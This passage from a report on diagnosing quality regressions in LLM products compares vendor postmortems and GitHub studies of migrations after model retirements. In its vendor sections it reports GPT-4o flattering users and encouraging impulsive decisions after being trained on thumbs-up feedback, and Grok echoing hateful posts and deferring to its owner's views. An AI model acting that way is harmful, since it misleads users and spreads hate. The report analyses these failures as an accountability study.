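The log-probability test can also miss changes. It found none in OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` between June and December 2025, but Himmelreich saw "yes" answers from the same snapshot fall by half in March 2026. The findings are compatible because the dates don't overlap, but the test might have missed the shift even if it had still been running. A safety filter that reacts to questions about killing people probably wouldn't react to the letter "x". The test would also miss a change that affects only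 the later part of a reply, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

Continuous monitoring provides a date for a model change. Suppose the shop edits its prompt on a Monday, complaints rise over the next two weeks, and the monitor reports a change at the vendor on the Thursday. An unrelated change would fall within a given two-week period about 3% of the time at the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, and about 8% of the time at Fireworks' rate. The timing therefore gives some reason to suspect the vendor's change, but the shop's own edit falls in the same two weeks, and the monitor doesn't measure the edit's effect. If complaints had already risen by Wednesday, the change on Thursday could not have started them. If they rose only afterward, the shop would still have to send its own questions with the old prompt to find out whether the vendor's change had harmed the answers.

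## Vendors' reports on regressions in their own products

An outside monitor can show when a hosted model changed, but not what the vendor did to it. The vendor's engineers can find out, because they can read the full prompt, load old weights, compare one group of servers with another and look up what the company deployed on a given day. Several companies have investigated regressions in products built on their own models and published their findings. These reports are the most direct evidence about real regressions, but each company was investigating itself and chose which results to publish.

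### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. The user describes a task, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, so it is the vendor and the application team at once. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, the complaints came from three changes to the product, and the API was unaffected:

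| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

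Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits. A dialog in the product announced the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Some never noticed it. One user wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that they had lost perhaps a day of work to the drop in quality before the cause became clear.

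The bug came from an attempt to save processing. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also stores the processed text of recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and clears it after a period without activity. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, since the cache was gone anyway. Instead, it dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Changing the history also made requests repeatedly miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

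Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but some customers normally worked this way. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the report, and estimated that he did more prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones.

The three changes looked like a worse model because each affected different users at different times. A user who had manually set the effort to high would not have noticed the new default, and one who never paused for an hour would not have encountered the bug. From March 26 to April 7, a user could have both problems. Both were gone after April 10, and the length limit took effect on April 16. Users who compared notes would have found that their symptoms and dates did not match. They had the model in common, and less thinking or a lost chain of reasoning produces work like that expected from a less capable model.

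Anthropic's staff also had trouble diagnosing the problems. They began investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and their tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from the engineers. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the builds customers used. The engineers took over a week to find the bug's cause.

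### Complaints that began before March

Some complaints concern February, before any of the three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a user named Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first toward editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

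Before Anthropic published its report, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied to the analysis, which put the drop in reasoning at about 67% by late February. He pointed out that a recent change hid the reasoning from the interface and from stored transcripts, so someone analyzing transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But he also named two changes that would have affected how much the model thought. "Adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long to think, became the default on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6. He dated the other change, medium effort, to March 3.

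Neither medium effort nor the later changes can explain a decline in February. Either Laurenzo's measure was distorted, or the new model and its new default contributed to the decline. Anthropic's report does not discuss adaptive thinking, so it does not settle which explanation is right. Cherny also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but within weeks Anthropic was calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

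### A prompt edit and a new model on the same day

The length limit is the clearest case of a prompt change and a model change shipping together. Opus 4.7 writes more than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic began adapting Claude Code to it a few weeks before the release. Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. By the time of the report, Opus 4.7 also had a higher default effort than Opus 4.6, so a user who switched to the new model could have had new weights, new instructions and a new effort setting at once.

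To find the cause, Anthropic used ablation, comparing scores with and without individual lines of the prompt. On one of its evaluations, it found that the length limit lowered the score by 3% on Opus 4.6 and by 3% on Opus 4.7. Running the prompt with and without the line on both models makes this a crossed test. If *a* is the score of Opus 4.6 without the line and *b* the score of Opus 4.7 without it, and if the 3% means three points in each case, the four cells are:

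| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the length limit | *a* | *b* |
| With the length limit | *a* − 3 | *b* − 3 |

The prompt line lowered scores by 3 on both models, which suggests that the prompt caused the drop. If the line had only clashed with the new model, scores would have fallen on Opus 4.7 alone, and if the new model had been the whole problem, removing the line would have made no difference. Where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores without the line, the interaction is (*b* − 3) − *b* − (*a* − 3) + *a* = 0. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

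However, Anthropic did not publish *a* and *b*, so nobody outside the company can calculate the effect of the model. If Opus 4.7 was five points better than Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, users who switched still gained two points. If it was two points worse, they lost five, and removing the line recovered only three. Willison concluded from the report that the models "were not to blame". That is right for the 3%, but it doesn't follow for every complaint about Opus 4.7.

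The 3% is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the evaluation. If a model completes 70% of the tasks and the engineers run 500 tasks with the line and 500 without, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.9 points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. With 5,000 tasks in each run, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the same drop would be convincing. Anthropic was also testing many lines on several evaluations, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a drop by chance. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

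Ablation can also mislead because the lines in a prompt interact. If the shoe shop's prompt contains both "Be brief" and "Answer in under a hundred words", removing either may change nothing, because the other still keeps the answers short. An engineer could then wrongly conclude that neither line causes the problem. If two lines do harm only in combination, removing either one fixes the whole problem, so each appears fully responsible. Anthropic states that the length limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", but does not say which ones. The ablation therefore supports removing the line from that prompt, but it does not show that the line would be harmful in a different one.

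Anthropic tested the edit for several weeks before release and found no regression. The investigation found the problem using a wider set of evaluations. Anthropic has not named the evaluation that showed it, so the reason the earlier tests missed it is not public. One guess is that a model partly works out its next step in the text between tool calls, so limiting that text would do the most harm in long tasks.

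What happened after April 20 is less clear. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence about any one instruction because the script targeted five model behaviors at once and InfoQ gives no measurements.

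### Tests for each model, and edits meant for one model

Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It will also test edits that might make the model less capable for longer and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the same build as customers. These measures address the problems in April, when Anthropic ran too few tests and many employees used a different version of the product.

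Anthropic has also instructed its developers to send model-specific edits only to the model they are intended for. The length limit was meant for Opus 4.7, which was wordy, but it also went to people still using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Limiting the prompt change to Opus 4.7 would also have removed a useful comparison. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 on April 16 had the new prompt on the old model, so a sudden loss of quality among them could not have come from Opus 4.7. If every prompt edit goes only to the new model, users get both changes at once or neither. Anthropic can still test each separately, but its customers will find that harder.

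Such joint changes are routine in Claude Code. When version 2.0 came out with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the instructions visible at runtime with those of the previous version. The system prompt had shrunk from 188 lines to 169, and the tool descriptions from 869 to 851. Anthropic cut the system prompt much more for the later Fable 5 models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that these models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them.

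### Grok's instructions and Grok's model

xAI used ablation in a more public crisis. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI paused the replies that evening. The company's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, was that a code update on the night of July 7 had added a set of outdated instructions to what the bot received. They were live for 16 hours. In other words, a change to the harness had produced a new prompt version.

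xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments" that narrowed the cause to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that tone in its reply. The last asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. xAI removed the outdated code and blamed the instructions, not the model.

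The explanation is specific and plausible, but xAI did not say how often the offensive replies appeared with and without each line, or whether it had tried the lines on another model. If removing the lines stopped the posts, the lines were necessary for the fault. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had announced an improved Grok a few days before the incident, and that update could also have been necessary, for instance by making the model follow such lines more literally. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe either the instructions or the model.

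A few days later, users found a different fault in xAI's new model, Grok 4. When asked to name in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the official system prompt contained no instruction to do this, only one to use sources that represented all sides. With no obvious line to remove, ablation would have been of little use. Changing the question from "Who do you support" to "Who should one support" still led to a fuller answer with more sources.

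xAI changed the system prompt first. A comment in the new version stated that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By July 15 the prompt told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Editing a prompt takes minutes, while retraining a model takes far longer, so a company may repair a model's fault in the prompt. The place of the first repair is therefore poor evidence of where the fault lay.

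### A prompt patch for a fault in GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o three months earlier shows how such a repair can mislead people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

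Meanwhile, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the first fix, writing that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison (2025) then obtained leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, although comparing the two prompts suggested it was. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt long before the problem began.

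If those reports are right, the old phrase had worked acceptably with the previous model. The regression began when the model changed and ended when OpenAI restored the old one, which is good evidence that the model update was necessary for the fault. The old phrase may also have contributed, if the new model followed it too strongly, but OpenAI published no scores that would show how much. The prompt edit reduced the flattery because an instruction can weaken a tendency that training has produced.

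The phrase is very close to the line about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's posts, yet the other company found that asking its chatbot to match the user's tone did not cause its own, less serious problem. The models and the surrounding instructions were different, and neither company published its tests, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason not to judge an instruction's effect just by reading it.

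In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI attributed the model's behavior to a combination of changes. The update included new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had also begun rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

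The tests before release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favorable results from users, even though a measure of whether people like an answer tends to favor flattery. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so users saw the model's personality change under the same name, with little explanation.

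### Codex, where no large cause turned up

OpenAI's investigation of its programming agent, Codex, had a more typical result. Complaints grew around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. On October 31, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large problem. The team believed that several smaller faults had combined with changes in how people used Codex.

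As part of its search, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. It tested versions of the command-line program from 0.40 onward and all prompt changes from the previous two months, and concluded that the prompt changes had not contributed. It also compared the exact text reaching the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, which OpenAI judged harmless.

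OpenAI found only small problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in the software that selects tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also replaces a conversation with a summary when it nearly fills the context window, and OpenAI's tests showed that performance fell with each further summary in a session. More users were having conversations long enough to be summarized, so average results could worsen without any change to the model or the prompt.

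The report describes no comparison between snapshots of the model. This omission matters because OpenAI had told API customers, in *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, that the snapshot behind GPT-5-Codex would be "regularly updated". Without a comparison, outsiders could not tell whether the weights had changed during those six weeks.

OpenAI also missed a fault in the harness. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a programmer known as johnzfitch traced it to a change that the developers had accepted on September 30 and released the next day. As a security measure, Codex deleted certain environment variables at startup, before the main program ran. These variables tell other programs where to find shared software, such as fast mathematical routines or the code for a graphics processor. Without them, programs started by Codex could still run but used slow substitutes. In one test, a calculation took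 0.239 seconds without the fault and 2.71 seconds with it, 11.3 times as long. Since there was no error message, a user would only have noticed that Codex was slow.

OpenAI's own records support the main claim. OpenAI fixed the problem in version 0.80.0 in January 2026, and in the notes for that version it mentions "10x+ performance regressions" and thanks johnzfitch for the investigation. The fix removes the startup code, which, according to the fix's description, was not a response to any known security issue. The deleted lines show that the code was inactive in debug builds, the versions that programmers use while looking for faults. The records don't confirm every detail of johnzfitch's account. He reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics processors, but those figures are not in OpenAI's notes. He writes that he shipped the fix, while the notes list it under another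 developer's name.

This fault can't explain the whole Codex regression. It appeared two weeks after the new model, when users were already complaining, and affected only people whose software relied on those variables. It slowed their programs but did not directly change the model's answers. It may have contributed to some of the complaints about slowness. OpenAI had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. Codex would probably also retry this way if a program had become ten times slower, though nobody has published a test of this.

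OpenAI had tested the affected versions but found no regression, presumably because its test tasks did not need the missing variables. A negative result applies only to the conditions tested, and conditions on some users' machines were different.

### Serving faults under an unchanged prompt and model

In August and September 2025, customers of Anthropic had worse answers with no change to the prompt or the model version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to faults in the serving layer:

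| Fault | Models | Period on Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 |
| Wrong settings that made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 at the latest |
| Compiler bug that could drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back September 4 to 12 |

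The wrong settings could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The compiler bug was in the program that translates code for the chips. In December 2024, Anthropic worked around a fault in choosing tokens, and the workaround also hid this deeper bug. In August 2025, Anthropic believed that new code had corrected the underlying cause, so it removed the workaround. The compiler bug did harm only in combination with the new code. Whether it appeared also depended on unrelated factors, such as how many requests the chip was processing, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

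Ordinary tests can miss a problem like the routing fault, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If the shoe shop had run its 200 test questions in mid-August, one or two would have gone to the wrong servers, and accuracy would have fallen by no more than a point even if those answers were all wrong. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic increased the share of requests affected. In the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%, or about 32 of the shop's 200 questions. Some customers had far more trouble than average, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go to the same one.

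If the shop had rewritten its refund instructions on August 29, comparing Sonnet 4 on the vendor's own service and on Amazon Bedrock could have helped it tell this fault from the effect of its rewrite. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. If the shop had sent the same questions with the same prompt to both services, a large gap in quality between the answers would have suggested a problem in the serving layer.

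Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On September 9, in the status page entries under *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two resolved bugs and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Only its later report mentioned the wrong settings that had affected Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had reversed on September 2.

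### What outsiders could check

The companies differed in how much they published that someone else could test:

| Incident | Open to an outside check | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2026 | Wording of the length limit; dates and version numbers | Name, size and scores of the evaluation; that the API was unaffected |
| Grok, 2025 | Wording of the three lines; later prompt edits | Results of the ablations; any role of the model |
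| GPT-4o, 2025 | Leaked prompts; change of tone after the rollback | Effects of the training changes; test results |
| Codex, 2025 | Code of the command-line program | Tests of prompts, hardware and servers |
| Anthropic's serving layer, 2025 | Code that reproduces the compiler bug | Shares of requests affected; the routing fault |

xAI made its prompts the easiest to follow. It put them on GitHub, where Willison (2025) could read the individual edits that answered the complaints about Grok 4, including one that told it not to trust web pages about its own identity. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude chat application, and Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, used them to build a history of the changes. That prompt, too, changed with the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not publish the prompt of Claude Code, the product in which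 the length limit did its damage.

But a published prompt only lets outsiders see an edit. To measure its effect in the original product, they would also need the old model and the rest of the request. In the Codex case the harness was public, so an outsider could find the change, reproduce the slowdown and give OpenAI's engineers something they could confirm. No outsider could have done the same for the hardware that OpenAI removed. Anthropic's statement that its API was unaffected in 2026 was partly checkable, because anyone who had been running outside tests for endpoint changes during those months could have compared their results with it.

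### The vendor's interest in where blame falls

A vendor has commercial reasons to prefer some explanations for a regression. If the fault lies in a prompt or a harness, the vendor can undo it in a day and keep selling the same model. A fault in the weights casts doubt on every product that uses them. Blaming an accident is also more comfortable than admitting a decision to save money. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. In 2026, it chose to lower the default effort and accept slightly less intelligent work. This also reduced the computing used per task, though the model itself did not change.

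Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning to shorten waits, but InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that the real purpose was to cut the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic's report mentions cost only as the user's cost of resuming a session, and Cherny explained that reprocessing a very long conversation could use up much of a customer's allowance. The company also told Fortune that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry. Anthropic may have had both motives. None of this shows that it misrepresented its reasons, and no outsider has the records needed to check.

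Some findings in these reports were awkward for the companies that published them. OpenAI blamed its own training for GPT-4o's flattery and disclosed that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that its paid API had been returning corrupted answers. These admissions are easier to believe than a statement that the company's main product was not at fault, because the company had little to gain by inventing them.

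A vendor's claim to have found a cause is also easier to test than its claim to have ruled one out. If Anthropic names a line in a prompt, a team with a similar line can remove it and check the effect on its own tasks. When OpenAI reports that prompt changes did not contribute to a regression, the claim depends on which tasks OpenAI tested, and the Codex report does not list them.

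## Studies of applications whose model was retired

After a vendor retires a model, it can still load the old weights to investigate its own product, but its customers can't. Outsiders can see part of how customers cope because many developers publish their code with a dated record of every change.

### How Kim collected and checked the migrations

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits in which developers replaced a retired model. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code, with a date and a short message from the developer. The search combined the names of retired models and services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". It covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

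Kim compared the commit messages with a table of 46 retirements from the vendors' pages. To count as a match, a message had to name a retired model and contain a verb such as "replace" or "switch". Kim removed commits by automated update programs, commits made more than 30 days before the vendor announced the retirement, and commits that moved an application from an older model to the retired one. Of the 5,139 commits left, 3,933 concerned models that the vendor had already shut down.

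Two graduate researchers from Kim's group then read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown for each vendor. They jointly judged that only 62% were genuine migrations. The others updated a list of models, moved to the model instead of away from it, or just mentioned its name.

These false matches affect the main result because they were more common before the shutdown. Of the matched commits for retired models, 72% came after the shutdown date. Kim weighted each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations, which raised the estimate to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. To illustrate with invented rates, if 70% of the later commits and 40% of the earlier ones were genuine, 72 later and 28 earlier commits would shrink to about 50 and 11 genuine migrations, and 50 out of 61 is 82%.

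### Late migrations and broken applications

The hand-checked sample supports a weaker claim than Kim's abstract, which describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. Of the genuine migrations after a shutdown, the two readers classed 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying. Some of these applications may not have been in use, and others may have stopped calling the old model before the shutdown and removed its name from the code later. If the 40% holds for all late migrations, about a third of all migrations were repairs after the shutdown. The true share could be higher, since a developer can fix a failure without describing it.

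Developers made only 9% of the late changes within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. After Kim excluded projects that mainly list models or route between them, 80% to 82% of changes were late at every level of project popularity. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of the commits were late both the first time and on later occasions, though fixes for the later retirements came sooner after the shutdown.

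In 8% of the genuine migrations (14 of 180), the application's code had hidden the failure by catching the vendor's error message and returning something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A team could easily mistake this for a regression in the prompt or the model. If the shoe shop's bot replied to every question with "Sorry, I can't find that order", the complaints would look like complaints about a worse model, although no model was answering.

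### Few signs of prompt changes or tests

Most of the migrations were small. For applications that only send prompts, without tools or document search, the median change was six added lines in two files. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it. Among developers who named the new model, most stayed with the same vendor, 8% switched, and 16% added a second vendor.

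Kim found that only 8% of the matched commits changed prompts and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and concludes that developers rename far more than they measure. That may well be right, but both figures come from keywords and cover all 5,139 matched commits, including the false matches. Developers can also run tests without mentioning them, and the code changes in 11% of the commits added an assertion or a line of evaluation. The 8% leaves out any prompt edits that followed in separate commits, because the search found only messages that named the retired model.

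Changing only the model's name keeps the prompt constant, so a team with saved answers can still compare the two models under the old prompt. But a new model often needs new settings too. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), GPT-5 accepts a reasoning effort of "minimal", while its recommended replacements don't. A developer who used that setting has to choose another, so the comparison reflects both the new model and the new setting.

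A team faces a lasting problem if it rewrites its prompt to suit the new model after the old one has been shut down, because it can no longer complete a crossed test by scoring the new prompt on the old model. By Kim's estimate, about four in five migrations happen too late for this, except where a customer can arrange further access. OpenAI, for example, may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Even a team that migrated a month before the shutdown would be unable to complete the test if it rewrote its prompt a month after the shutdown.

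Kim's data don't measure the quality of the applications' answers, so they can't show how often this matters. They also cover only public projects, and a company with paying customers and a private repository may plan its migrations better. Abandoned projects never make a migration commit. GitHub's search limits cut off some results in busy months.

### Whether longer notice helps

Developers were more often late for Anthropic's retirements (89%, after Kim's correction) than for OpenAI's (66%) or Google's (64%). Anthropic also gave the shortest notice. These are some of the individual retirements, with uncorrected shares:

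| Retired model or service | Vendor | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

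Kim fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a late migration (late ones divided by early ones) to the length of notice:

log(odds of a late migration) = constant − 1.36 × log(days of notice).

According to this model, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by 2^(−1.36), or about 0.39. If 90% of migrations would have been late (odds of 9 to 1), twice the notice would reduce that to about 78% (3.5 to 1).

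The coefficient's standard error of 0.09 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the regression uses many commits but the length of notice varies only between the 13 retirements. When Kim compared the retirements themselves, the rank correlation was −0.53 (p = 0.06).

Much of the pattern also depends on the Assistants API, an interface for building assistants that OpenAI shut down in August 2026 after a year's notice. Kim points out that leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Among the other retirements Kim lists with a known notice period, the average late share was 89% for the six with 60 to 114 days' notice and 77% for the five with 179 to 234 days. This modest difference is confounded, because the first six came from Anthropic and the other five from OpenAI. The two companies may have different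 kinds of customers, or may differ in how well their warnings reach the right people. Some developers learned of a retirement only from the error message, for instance because the vendor's email had gone to a contractor who held the account.

A firm date seems to matter as well. Google published an earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, later set March 31, 2026 as the firm date, and then moved it to June 1. From February to July, developers made a steady 23 to 29 commits a week to move off the model, with no increase around either date. In the week after each of three Anthropic retirements, developers made 25 times as many such commits as in a typical week before. Kim can't tell from the commits whether Google shut the model down gradually or whether few of the projects depended on it.

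For a crossed test, the time during which the old model and its chosen successor are both available matters more than the length of notice. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. In early August, it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, released on September 29, 73 days before the shutdown. By December 1, according to TecAdmin, it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol. That model does not appear in OpenAI's *Changelog* up to November 5, so developers who followed the latest advice had about five weeks at most to run it beside GPT-5.

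### The retirement of October 23, 2026

Kim's study ended before the largest retirement so far. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and several other models on October 23. It appears to have done so on schedule. Four days after the planned date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article on a Brazilian technology site, that OpenAI had shut down the listed models. TecAdmin later reported the same about o3-mini and o4-mini, and by November 18 OpenAI had removed all the listed models from its list of upcoming retirements.

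Neither Batista nor TecAdmin counts the applications that failed. OpenAI had given 184 days' notice of the October 23 retirement. For four earlier OpenAI retirements with 179 to 183 days' notice, Kim's data show that between 59% and 97% of migrations came late, so it would not be surprising if a large share also came late this time.

OpenAI's warning was hard to use. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer pointed out that the email listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` without the snapshot behind it, and gave an October date for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, which had been unavailable since March. The developer compiled a corrected list for others to use in their code.

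Others objected to losing fine-tuned models they had spent a great deal of time on. Customers make these models by training a base model further on their own examples, which puts part of the application's behavior in the weights instead of the prompt. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with the base models they were built on. A customer can train a new base model on the same examples, but OpenAI plans to close self-serve training to existing customers as well, from January 6, 2027. After that, many will have to put into a prompt what they used to put into training. The prompt and the model will then have to change together, and customers won't be able to find out how the new prompt would have worked on the old model. Kim found that migrations from fine-tuned models were by far the largest, with a median of 693 added lines.

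OpenAI gave less notice for the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On October 14, it announced that it would shut them down three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its policy seems to require six months' notice for these models, and its deprecations page gives no reason for the shorter period. In a thread title on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". In another thread, a developer was looking for archived outputs of a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot that OpenAI had retired in 2024.

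### What developers record about their prompts

A team that can't run the old model has to rely on its records, and earlier evidence suggests that records of prompt changes are thin. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public projects up to August 2024. It includes only Python projects with at least 50 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity), ten contributors and six months of active development, so these were not abandoned experiments.

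The changes came with 931 commit messages. With the help of a language model, the researchers found that 204 of them (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Most of these were as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62, about one in 15 of all the messages, gave any detail, and three of those concerned a change of model or other technology, for example "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo".

When developers change a prompt without documenting why, the repository still keeps the exact text of each version, so a team can run an old prompt on a new model. But the reason for the change is lost. Developers often add an instruction to correct one model's mistake, and two years later a colleague who finds "Do not quote column names" can't tell whether it still has a purpose. The colleague could remove it and test the new model, but that wouldn't show why the old model had needed it.

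Tafreshipour and colleagues classed 59.7% of the commits with prompt changes as work on new features, so the application's code usually changed at the same time. If quality fell after such a commit, the team would have to separate the effect of the prompt change from that of the code change before it could compare either with the effect of a model change. The figure is rough because a language model classified the commits, and the best earlier methods of this kind were right only about half the time.

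Tests were even rarer. The researchers looked at 101 projects with documented changes to check whether prompt changes had the effects developers intended. Only seven had test cases or sample inputs they could use. In four of these, the model's output changed as intended. In two it did not change, and in one it changed in a way the developer had not asked for.

Some edits left a prompt contradicting itself. In one project, a developer reduced the chunk size in a code-writing instruction from 400 lines to 150, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. The researchers confirmed 15 such cases. Such a contradiction may do no harm for months if the current model happens to follow the intended line, then cause a regression when a new model follows the other one.

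Kim found that developers write the model's name into the source code. This is inconvenient when they have to change the name, but it helps in telling prompt changes from model changes, because the repository then contains a dated history of both the prompt and the model name. Teams that stored their prompts on OpenAI's platform had them outside that history. OpenAI set a shutdown date of November 30, 2026 for stored prompts and told developers to move them into their code. It set the same date for its Evals platform, where some teams kept their tests.

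### Tursio's prompts on three models

The company Tursio has published a more detailed account of a forced migration to another model. Its product lets employees search their company's databases by asking questions in ordinary language. The product uses language models to turn each question into database operations such as filtering, grouping and sorting, and makes an average of 33 model calls per question.

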